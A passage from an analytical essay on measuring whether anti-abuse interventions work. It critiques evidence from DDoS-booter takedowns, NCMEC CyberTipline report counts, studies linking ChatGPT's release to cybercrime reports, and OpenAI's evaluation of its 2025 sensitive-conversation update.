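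Two years of data include only two Christmases, and the takedown came just before one of them. Hopscotch has run since 2014, so an analyst could estimate the usual Christmas pattern from several more years. Daily counts could also help, because a sharp drop on 14 or 15 December, before most schools closed, would suggest that the takedown caused it rather than the holidays.

### Why the May wave seemed to do nothing

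Takedowns may lose their effect when police repeat them. After the December wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the May wave, all 11 returned. Among the nine that police took down both times, the median time from registering a new domain to being back online was one hour across the two waves. Vu and colleagues think operators were better prepared in May.

The May wave mostly hit booters that had already shown they could recover. The 23 that gave up after December could not be seized again. The 100% return rate among the survivors therefore doesn't show that operators in general had become harder to discourage.

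The May wave was also much smaller, with 11 booters seized compared with 48 in the earlier wave. The earlier wave went with a 13% fall in the booters' own totals, so if each seizure had the same effect in May, those totals would have fallen by about 3%. The 95% interval for May runs from −9% to +9%, so the study couldn't have detected a fall that small. The decoy data are even less precise. The results are good evidence against a large effect in May, but they don't show that each seizure had less effect than before.

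To test for diminishing effects, researchers would need waves that removed similar shares of the market at similar times of year. The share of attacks matters more than the number of domains. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the research team, the two largest booters, which made up over half of the self-reported attacks, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. If their output didn't change, the raw fall in the total from about 55 million to 45 million attacks a week means the other booters' output fell by more than a third.

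### Visits collapsed while attacks recovered

The takedown looks much more successful when measured by website visits than by the number of attacks. The booters that returned after December usually had domain names very similar to their old ones, but they received 80–90% fewer visits than the seized domains had. The number of attacks returned to its earlier level after about six weeks.

Both findings can be true, because visits to the new domains measure how well the seized businesses recovered, while attack counts cover the whole market. A customer who moved to a booter that police hadn't seized would count as a lost visitor, but the number of attacks might not change. The same displacement problem arose with the deepfake forums. There is fairly good evidence that customers knew where else to go, since a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized domain also visited another.

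Visits are also a poor measure of attacks because some customers use software that orders attacks automatically. One such customer was still requesting three-hour attacks from a booter months after it was seized. None of these requests led to an attack, but a count of requests would have included them all. The equivalent mistake for an AI product would be to count every refused prompt as completed misuse.

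An evaluator can judge whether the police damaged particular businesses by counting visits to their sites and operators who quit. The December wave of takedowns did well on those measures, but victims care about the number and severity of attacks, which the takedowns reduced for a few weeks at best.

### Two studies of the 2018 takedown

Researchers had already disagreed about an earlier takedown. On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at two internet providers and at a major internet exchange, where networks pass data to each other. It compared the 30 days before the seizure with the 30 days after, and did the same for 40 days.

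Traffic sent to the servers that reflect attacks fell sharply. Requests to one type of server, Memcached, fell by 72–78% at the exchange and by at least 93% at one of the providers. But the researchers found no significant fall in the traffic from these servers to victims, or in the number of systems under attack. They conclude that seizing booters' websites doesn't help victims, because the reflecting servers stay online for others to use.

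Reflection attacks need requests, so most of the missing requests probably weren't producing much attack traffic. Some may have come from people scanning for servers to exploit. Attackers may also have switched to servers that send larger replies. In either case, an evaluator who measured only requests would have greatly overstated the benefit to victims.

The finding about victims does not rule out a fall in smaller attacks, which are enough to disconnect someone playing a game at home. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if its traffic peaked above one gigabit per second and came from more than ten servers. These rules excluded 78% of the apparent targets.

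Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, found a larger effect from the same takedown. Using decoy servers and a model with monthly adjustments, they estimated that attacks ran 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. They suggest that Kopp and colleagues found a smaller effect because they had only four months of data and so did not account for seasonal variation. The choice of outcome probably matters too, because decoys record requests to reflecting servers, and Kopp and colleagues also found a fall in those requests.

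### Seizures, sentences and adverts

Collier and colleagues also compared different kinds of police and court action. They fitted a trend to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, looked for periods when the count dropped well below it, and matched those periods to events. HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters after a call from the FBI. Webstresser was the biggest booter of its time, vDOS was another booter, and Mirai was a network of hijacked devices used for attacks.

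| Event | Attacks against expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Looking for causes after finding the dips makes it easier to find a match by luck. The researchers' timeline lists 12 dated events in this period, not counting an advertising campaign. If a dip counts as a match when it starts within two weeks after an event, a randomly timed dip has about a one in six chance of matching. It is very unlikely that all five dips matched by luck, but one or two might have.

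The December 2018 estimate also has a timing problem, because the eight-week slump after the Mirai sentencing lasted until the FBI's takedown. According to the model, attacks were already 40% below the expected level before the takedown and 32% below it afterwards. One long slump with some other cause could explain both figures. However, the booters' own totals show a large drop at the takedown, and an unusual number of booters went offline that week, so the takedown probably had some effect of its own.

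Christmas also complicates the estimate, because each of the three Christmases in the data falls within one of the periods in the table, so the model had no ordinary Christmas to learn from. Collier and colleagues expected attacks to rise during school holidays, but Vu and colleagues later wrote that declines around Christmas are common. The takedown's effect is larger than it looks if attacks normally rise at Christmas, and smaller if they normally fall.

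The evidence is somewhat better for a cheaper measure, the NCA's search adverts, which ran from late December 2017 to June 2018 and appeared only to people in Britain. With attacks on each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 for Britain and rose from 5.3 to 6.8 for the US. Comparing the two countries allows for anything that affected both, including Christmas. However, the adverts started around the time a British court sentenced a teenager in the vDOS case, and two countries are a small sample. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term results.

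### Reporting an effect week by week

The average effect again depends on how long the study runs. A takedown that cuts attacks by 39% for six weeks and has no effect afterwards cuts them by an average of 20% over 12 weeks and 4.5% over a year.

Vu and colleagues tested different start dates, end dates and durations, and kept those that fitted best. Their model assumes that the effect is constant within the chosen window and zero outside it, so a reduction that faded slowly over four months might appear as a strong effect lasting six weeks. Separate estimates for periods fixed in advance, such as weeks 1–2, 3–6, 7–12 and 13–26, would show the course of the recovery. Each estimate would have a wider margin of error, but this is worth accepting when the question is how quickly people adapt.

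If attacks were growing before a takedown, a return to their old number isn't a full recovery. In the model by Collier and colleagues, attacks grew by about 1% a week, so a count back at its old level ten weeks after a takedown would still be almost 10% below the trend.

### Adaptation or an unrelated rise

Details of who carried out the attacks, and how, can help show whether a recovery is due to adaptation or to something else.

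After December 2022, the recovery came from many small services. This looks like adaptation, with new sellers filling the gap the police had made, but it isn't conclusive because new booters also open in normal times. The evidence of adaptation is stronger for the 2018 takedown, after which growth resumed in March as one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. The end of the holidays can't easily explain a rise that late.

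From March 2019, the attacks that booters reported kept growing, while the decoys recorded a roughly flat number of reflection attacks. Collier and colleagues think, based on separate research on booter communities, that booters were moving to networks of hijacked devices that attack targets directly. An analyst with only the decoy data would have credited the police with a lasting reduction in attacks.

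This is also why agreement between Hopscotch and AmpPot is weaker evidence than it seems. Both use decoys, so a switch to direct attacks would make both counts fall even if the number of victims stayed the same. Agreement between a decoy network and Netscout's customer alerts is more convincing, because the two sources are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Comparisons with places the takedown barely affected could also help. In 2018, attacks on France fell only 1% below the expected level, while those on the US fell 49% below it, possibly because French customers used different booters. If attacks had then risen in both countries in March, the likelier explanation would be a general rise, whereas adaptation would be the likelier explanation if they had risen only in the US.

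The choice of data source matters even more now. Decoys would miss most of the attacks that Netscout observed in the first half of 2026, because 64.4% were direct attacks, according to *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026). Netscout counted 9.1 million attacks worldwide in that period, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. But another security company, Link11, found 42% fewer attacks on European organisations. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that decline under a subheading that credits law enforcement.

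Police seized more than 50 domains in April 2026, but the seizures are unlikely to explain most of the European fall, because even a 40% reduction lasting six weeks would lower a half-year total by only about 9%. Other measures also overlapped with the seizures. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that authorities had disrupted four large networks of hijacked devices a month earlier. *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds that Europol's campaign now includes search adverts and the removal of more than 100 links from search results.

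### How seizing a site differs from changing a model

The six-week recovery doesn't predict how long an AI safeguard would reduce misuse. The owner of a seized booter loses income until the site returns, and can often restore it within a day by registering a new domain. Police can take years to act again. Greig reports that they seized NightmareStresser in September 2026 after taking another of its domains in 2022. When an AI company adds a filter to a model that runs only on its own servers, users can't restore the old version. They have to get around the filter or go elsewhere, and the company can respond to each workaround with another update.

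A filter is weaker than a seizure in other ways. A seizure shuts down the whole service and comes with a threat of arrest, and some booter operators told their customers they were quitting because of it. A user whose prompt is refused usually faces no such threat and can try different wording within seconds. Users could therefore do much of their adapting to a filter in the first few days, and weekly counts might miss it.

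Models with downloadable weights are closer to booters, because people who have copies of an old version can keep using it and passing it on after the developer releases a safer one. Similarly, one booter operator offered the site's source code for sale after the December seizures.

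## Abuse-report counts that moved when reporting changed

The organisations that counted booter attacks kept counting the same way after the police acted. Abuse-report counts are often less stable, because the detection rate can change several-fold when a company starts a new scan or fall by half when a law changes.

### One checkbox with several meanings

The reporting form for the CyberTipline, NCMEC's hotline for suspected child sexual abuse material, has a "Generative AI" checkbox. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the hotline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

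About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which was scanning data Amazon had gathered to train its models. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon removed the material before training but hadn't told child safety officials where it came from. The scans used hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This method finds old pictures of real children, and Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

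Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the checkbox allowed the confusion. A company might tick it because a user made an abuse image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt. It might also tick it, as Amazon did, because an old image turned up in training data. Companies can explain why they ticked it in a free-text field, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint.

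Many of these reports may not have concerned abuse material. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Without that percentage, nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of the 1.1 million reports were genuine.

The public had no way to know any of this for six months. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, or 78%. Pfefferkorn points out that the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

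### How the total misleads

Suppose that most AI companies had adopted a new safeguard against abuse images on 1 January 2025, and an analyst could judge it only by the annual report totals. Reports grew about 14-fold from 2023 to 2024. Another 14-fold rise would have brought them to about 955,000 in 2025. The actual total was 57% higher than that, so the safeguard would seem to have made misuse much worse.

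Whether the safeguard appears to have worked depends on which of Amazon's reports the analyst removes. Removing the 1.1 million from the 2025 total leaves about 400,000, which is 58% below the projection and makes the safeguard look very successful. But Amazon AI Services also sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the box ticked, removing them as well lowers the 2024 figure to about 36,000 and the projection to about 280,000, so the 2025 count is again above the projection, this time by 43%. Two earlier years are far too few to fit a trend, but even ten years of totals wouldn't help much if a single company could multiply the count by changing a setting.

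The distortion could easily go the other way in 2026. If Amazon stopped these scans or raised its threshold, the total could fall by more than 70%, and any safeguard released that January would seem to have worked. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI had become more useful in the early months of 2026, so the 2026 figures may not be comparable with the 2025 ones.

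NCMEC has since published the following breakdown, in which most figures are minimums.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, no prompt included | 145,000 |
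| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

The relevant row depends on the safeguard. If the safeguard stops a model from producing abuse images, the 7,000 reports of users making or possessing them are the closest measure of the misuse it is meant to prevent. But that row would be 20 times as large if all 133,000 unexplained reports belonged in it. A filter that detects abuse images when users upload them would probably raise the counts of 30,000 and 145,000, because the company can report each upload it blocks.

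NCMEC adds three of these rows and says more than 182,000 reports involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. About 80% of those reports included no text prompt, so they give little evidence of what the user was trying to do.

Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material was a fair correction of the coverage, but it looks too strong given the full-year figures. Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a full-year total matching NCMEC's figure without Amazon, while the smaller rows in the table add up to about 330,000. On either figure, reports from the other companies at least doubled in the second half of the year.

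Even this increase may not mean that abuse doubled. OpenAI sent 75,000 of the 105,000 reports in the first half, so without Amazon's reports, the count mostly reflects what OpenAI detects and how many people use its products. The later growth could have come from more users, better detection or more abuse, and we can't separate these causes using the published figures.

The checkbox also misses a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. If companies had flagged as many as the staff found, their count would have been about 14 times as high with no change in what offenders did.

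In a separate count, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for abuse material and confirm what they find, reports finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Human confirmation removes most false alarms, but the count still depends on how much and where the analysts search. I think AI-generated abuse material probably did increase, but none of these series is good enough to show by how much, and evaluating a safeguard would require that figure.

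Laws can change the count in the same way. The REPORT Act of 2024 required US companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already had to for abuse images. In 2025, enticement reports rose 158% to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC says the new duty affected both figures and describes the trafficking count as a more realistic reflection of a crime that isn't new. Judged by these data, an AI safeguard against grooming released in early 2025 would have appeared to make the problem much worse.

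### Two gaps in European law

EU privacy rules generally restrict scanning of private messages without users' consent. In late 2020, those rules came to cover many messaging services, and companies weren't sure they could keep looking for abuse material. Reports to NCMEC from EU-based accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. In 2021, the EU introduced a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning.

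Hardly anyone thinks abuse fell by 58%. The law didn't make abuse harder, and offenders who knew companies had stopped scanning would have had less reason to be careful. If the number of offences stayed the same, the detection rate fell to 42% of its earlier level.

The usual statistical checks wouldn't reveal the mistake. An interrupted time series would show a large drop at the right date. A synthetic control built from reports about other countries would show it too, because companies could still scan messages there. A placebo test would probably rank the EU first. These methods would correctly estimate the effect on reports, but that estimate would be useless for measuring the effect on abuse. If an AI company had released a safeguard in Europe that same week that cut offences by 10%, reports would have fallen by 62%, and almost none of that drop would have been due to the safeguard.

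The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. When it lapsed, NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* recalled the 58% fall and said that platforms could no longer scan voluntarily. But Manaud's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning. The European Commission wouldn't comment on whether this was legal. A new exemption took effect on 31 July.

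The most useful counts come from Germany, where the federal police (BKA) had warned of a drastic fall in tips. The BKA received 91,242 tips from NCMEC between January and May 2026, about 604 a day, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2026). BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) reports 205,728 tips for 2024, about 562 a day.

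The five-month total covers three months before the lapse and two after it. Meister (2026) obtained monthly figures for *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, which reports a slight decline, with the BKA still receiving more than 500 tips a day. If that rate held through April and May, the total implies at most about 670 a day before the lapse, so tips fell by no more than about a quarter. With the same total, a repeat of the 58% fall would have left only about 330 a day. The BKA told Meister that the numbers regularly fluctuate and that it couldn't yet establish a specific link to the lapse.

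Comparing the two gaps strengthens the case that reduced scanning caused the fall in tips in 2020. The legal uncertainty was similar both times, but in 2026 the largest companies said they would keep scanning, and the German count barely moved. If the change in the law had affected offenders directly, tips should have fallen sharply both times.

The comparison is inexact because private messages had become a smaller source of reports. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, cites Commission figures showing that messages accounted for 36% of reports in 2024. Companies could still scan public posts and cloud storage during the lapse, so even a complete halt to message scanning would have cut reports by about 36%, not 58%. Germany may also differ from the rest of the EU.

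The German figures show that reports can continue for two months without the exemption. That is a narrower point than Meister's claim that they prove the exemption unnecessary. The companies had other legal arguments for scanning, and some might have stopped scanning if a court had rejected those arguments or if the gap had lasted for years.

Breyer also says that reports from the US have halved since 2022 because more services encrypt messages. This change is harder to spot than a lapse in the law because it has no single date. An analyst who fitted a trend to such data would project the decline forward. If encryption then spread more slowly, a safeguard released at that point would seem to have increased abuse.

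### ChatGPT's release and reports of cybercrime

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used an interrupted time series to test whether the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 increased cybercrime. Evaluating a safeguard means looking for a decrease instead, but the problem is the same because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once and the data are reports.

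Luu and Samuel's first dataset comes from AbuseIPDB, a site where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks, spam and other abuse. It contains 464,190,074 reported addresses from 1 January 2022 to 29 October 2023. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days, so they recovered the older lists from a web archive. The second dataset contains 281,115 cryptocurrency scam reports that victims and others submitted to Chainabuse from 1 January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

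They fitted a segmented regression to the weekly counts that allowed for a jump and a change in slope at ChatGPT's release. As a check, they fitted a second model in which each week's error could depend on the previous week's. For Chainabuse, this second model also included the price of Bitcoin, since higher prices might attract more scammers. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

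| Weekly count | Estimate | Segmented regression | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | Jump at release | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +1,120,000 (518,000 to 1,720,000) |
| AbuseIPDB | Change in weekly growth | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,961) | −16,670 (−56,600 to +23,200) |
| Chainabuse | Jump at release | +722 (416 to 1,028) | +700 (58 to 1,342) |
| Chainabuse | Change in weekly growth | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) | +13.6 (−10.2 to +37.4) |

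If the earlier trends had continued, AbuseIPDB would have recorded about 4.6 million addresses in the week of the release, and Chainabuse about 950 scams. The jumps are increases of about 24% and 76% over those levels. Both remain statistically significant in the second model.

The AbuseIPDB effect began as a jump of 1.12 million, then shrank by 16,670 a week. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial because the weekly figure is tiny next to the jump, but over 48 weeks it adds up to about 800,000, more than 70% of the jump. At the end of the study, the count was only about 6% above the old trend. The decline isn't statistically significant, so the effect may have lasted, but the data don't show that it did.

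Luu and Samuel also describe a sustained rise in cryptocurrency scams. They base this on the change in growth of 10.2 reports a week, which was barely significant in the first model and not significant in the second. They write that the findings remain significant after controlling for Bitcoin's price, but this is true only of the jump.

The Chainabuse data also has an unexplained gap. The fitted values of an ordinary regression should add up to the total number of reports it used. They come within about 2% of the stated total for AbuseIPDB, but for Chainabuse they add up to only about 163,000 of the stated 281,115. The regression may have left out some reports, but the paper doesn't mention this, and which reports were left out could affect the size of the jump.

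### Other explanations for the jumps

AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse depend on people and organisations choosing to report, and the study doesn't adjust for how many did. AbuseIPDB lets companies connect their security systems so that reports go in automatically. If a few large networks connected in December 2022, the count could have risen by a quarter without any increase in attacks. Many new users, or another database's records added in bulk, could likewise have raised Chainabuse's count without any increase in abuse. Both sites presumably have records of when each account began reporting, so they could check.

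The timing is also odd for an effect of ChatGPT. Criminals had to hear about the tool, learn what it could do and build it into their work, so a gradual rise seems much more likely than a jump in the first week. If the effect had built up evenly to 1.12 million over six months, it would have added about 43,000 addresses a week, but the AbuseIPDB estimate is a sudden jump followed by a decline. A segmented regression can make a fast rise look like a jump, so this doesn't rule ChatGPT out. Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI-driven scams and that security tools improved, which might explain the later decline but not the sudden start.

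The paper reports no placebo test, though one would be easy to run. If the same analysis found a jump of similar size at a made-up release date in September or October 2022, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause. The paper also treats ChatGPT as the first commercial generative AI model, but the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was already on sale, and anyone could download the image generator Stable Diffusion from August 2022.

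The AbuseIPDB data also contain only one December, which begins the day after ChatGPT's release, so the model can't separate an ordinary winter rise from an effect of AI. Police seized dozens of booter domains two weeks after the release, though this should have lowered the count if it had any effect.

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Customers who had lost money were obvious targets for people offering fake refunds, and the news may have made others more likely to report old losses. Bitcoin's price is a poor measure of these effects because it fell while the reasons to report scams increased. In the second model, the price had no detectable relationship with the number of reports, so including it did little to rule out other influences from the crypto market.

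A control series would have helped with most of these problems. Luu and Samuel say that adding one can rule out alternative explanations, but they don't use one. If the records include the type of abuse, an analyst could compare phishing, which involves a lot of writing, with automated scans from machines that criminals infected years earlier. ChatGPT should have affected phishing much more than the scans. If both rose by a quarter in the same week, growth in reporting would be the better explanation.

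Luu and Samuel caution that observational data often don't account for every confounding factor and readers should be careful about inferring causation. They still present the results as empirical support for warnings about AI and crime. The study is decent evidence that both counts rose around the end of 2022. It gives little reason to think ChatGPT was the cause, although AI may well have increased cybercrime in ways these data couldn't show.

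### How to keep the measurement constant

An analyst can account for growth in the number of reporters by using a fixed panel, which counts only reports from a chosen set of organisations that reported throughout the study. For AbuseIPDB, this would mean counting only addresses reported by accounts that had been active since early 2022. A fixed panel would also suit the CyberTipline, because just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025 and five of them sent more than 75% of the total.

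But a fixed panel wouldn't have prevented the confusion over Amazon, which had already reported in 2024. Its reports went from about 84 a day to more than 2,000 because it changed what it scanned. The analyst also needs to know when each member changed its methods, and should look at the members separately. Suppose five companies send 100 reports each, and one of them then sends 25 times as many. The total rises from 500 to 2,900, but the median stays at 100. A fixed panel also misses new products, which is a serious weakness if misusers are moving to them.

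When a company changes its own detection, it needs to measure the trend with a frozen classifier, using the same version and threshold on data from before and after the safeguard. It can still use a better detector to protect users, as long as it doesn't use that detector's count to measure the trend. The list used for hash matching also needs to stay fixed, because a growing list finds more files even if users upload the same ones. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million file fingerprints with 78 companies.

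If the company has deleted the old data, it can run both detectors side by side for a few weeks. If the old one flags 400 conversations and the new one flags 600 on the same traffic, dividing the new detector's later counts by 1.5 makes them roughly comparable with the earlier series, but only while the mix of misuse stays similar. NCMEC could do something similar when it replaces its single AI checkbox with more detailed options. It told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation of its reporting system, which will create another break in the data without such a comparison.

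A frozen classifier also gets worse as people learn to evade it. If they switch to wording it can't recognise, the count falls and the safeguard appears to work. Audits of random samples can catch this, because reviewers also look at conversations the classifier didn't flag.

For example, suppose a product has a million conversations in a week and the classifier flags 1,000. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged conversations and find that 80% are misuse, which implies 800 real cases. They also check 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find two cases, which implies that the classifier missed about 200. The estimated total is 1,000 cases, of which the classifier detected 80%. Repeating the audit after an update shows whether that detection rate has changed.

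The unflagged sample contained only two cases, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 25 to 720 for the number missed and about 53% to 97% for the detection rate. Reviewers can narrow these ranges by checking more of the conversations that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Reading random private conversations raises the same objection as scanning messages in Europe. Checking flagged material takes much less work. Amazon could have estimated its false positive rate to within about five percentage points by reviewing 400 randomly chosen reports.

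User reports and proactive detection should be separate series, because different things cause errors in each. A new scan, for example, can find more abuse without directly changing how many victims come forward. In the European case, user reports would have been a useful comparison for the 58% fall. If they had stayed level while reports from scans fell sharply, that would have been strong evidence of a change in detection.

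Published totals hide this comparison. Companies sent all but 170,193 of the 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, so the total would have fallen by only 0.4% if public reports had halved. About 5,700 reports came directly from victims, more than twice as many as in 2024. Victim reports are closer to actual harm than company reports are, but they also rise when more victims learn that the hotline exists. An analyst using them to judge a safeguard would also need to track awareness of the hotline, for example by regularly surveying young people.

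## ChatGPT's October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

Abuse reports depend on who sends them, but a company that keeps conversation logs can grade its model's answers directly. OpenAI did this after it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. Because these people were not attempting misuse, the figure doesn't measure misuse rates, but a company could evaluate a safeguard against misuse in the same way.

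### What OpenAI changed and measured

The update covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's responses or giving advice. OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help.

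OpenAI made other changes at about the same time. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By 28 September, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025), had said that tests of this routing had begun. OpenAI compared the October results with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, so its live-traffic figures may include the routing's effect.

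The table shows its three sets of results. An automated grader scored the test, and clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones.

| Subject | Bad answers in live traffic, against August | Good answers on a hard test, August to October | Bad answers on that test | Bad answers according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | −65% | 27% to 92% | −89% | −39% |
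| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | 77% to 91% | −61% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance | −80% | 50% to 97% | −94% | −42% |

The clinicians' figures look low. OpenAI had already said GPT-5 reduced bad answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A further 65% cut would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. They were judging especially difficult conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

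Disagreement among the clinicians could explain more of it, since they reached the same verdict only 71–77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, if the true share of bad answers fell from 50% to 17.5% (a 65% reduction), the clinicians would record a fall from 50% to about 27% (a 45% reduction).

The live-traffic figures have a different weakness because these conversations are very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector searches a million messages, finds 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,090 messages, more than 90% of them false alarms. If the false alarm rate then doubled, and the model answered the wrongly flagged messages well, the share of bad answers among flagged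 messages would roughly halve even though the model had not changed.

OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers. It published no margin of error for the live-traffic reductions and didn't say how many answers it had graded.

### Three estimates that are easy to confuse

A fixed test gives the old and new models the same prompts, but the choice of prompts can favour the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the old and new models each failed on 10% of prompts, but never on the same ones, the old model would score 0% on a test built from its own failures and the new model would score 100%.

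On two older self-harm tests in the addendum, bad answers fell by 44% and 47%, about half as much as on the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance. The update may have helped less with self-harm, but the choice of prompts could also explain the difference.

A paired replay uses ordinary logged conversations instead. The developer cuts each conversation off after a user's message, has both models write the next answer, and grades both answers the same way. Because both models receive identical requests, a change in what users ask can't affect the comparison.

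The rate of bad answers in live traffic before and after the update depends on both the model and its users. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 sensitive conversations a week. In August, 9,000 are straightforward and 1,000 are difficult. The old model responds badly in 1% of the straightforward ones and 20% of the difficult ones, and the new model in 0.5% and 8%. By October, 3,000 are difficult.

| Conversations | Old model, bad answers | New model, bad answers | Change |
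|---|---|---|---|
| August's (9,000 straightforward, 1,000 difficult) | 290 | 125 | −57% |
| October's (7,000 straightforward, 3,000 difficult) | 670 | 275 | −59% |
| Live traffic (August's with the old model, October's with the new) | 290 | 275 | −5% |

The replay shows a large improvement whichever month's conversations the developer uses, but the number of bad answers in live traffic barely changes. The right estimate of the update's effect depends on why the conversations became more difficult. If the cause was something unrelated, such as a frightening news story, the old model would have given 670 bad answers in October, and the update prevented 395 of them. If users were pushing harder because the new model was more cautious, there would have been closer to 290 bad answers without the update, and it prevented only about 15.

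OpenAI didn't explain whether its 65–80% figure came from a replay or from comparing live traffic in two periods. It described the self-harm figure as a reduction it had "observed" as it rolled out the changes, which suggests that figure came from live traffic.

### When replay and live traffic disagreed

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later published results from both methods in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They replayed users' conversations with one model on its successor, forecast how often the successor would give 20 kinds of bad answer, and compared the forecasts with live traffic after its release. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, not the default model that OpenAI updated in October.

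For disallowed sexual content, the three kinds of estimate differed widely. On a fixed set of hard prompts, the share of disallowed answers fell from 6.6% with GPT-5.1 to 3.9% with GPT-5.2. In the replay, it fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 answers. In live traffic, it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

Changes in the conversations seem to explain the rise. GPT-5.2's rate was about 100 per 100,000 on replayed conversations from its own time in use, 2.7 times its rate on those from GPT-5.1's. That increase more than offset the one-third improvement on the older conversations.

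GPT-5.2 itself, along with users, may have contributed to the harder conversations. A replayed conversation includes earlier answers from the model in use at the time. If GPT-5.2 was more likely to continue a mildly sexual story, more of its conversations would have reached an explicit request. Replaying one answer at a time can't capture that effect.

Replay still did better than the hard prompts. When the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with a 65% reduction (a factor of 2.9). But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay didn't fully reproduce the live product. Overall, the forecasts for that model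 were no better than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue.

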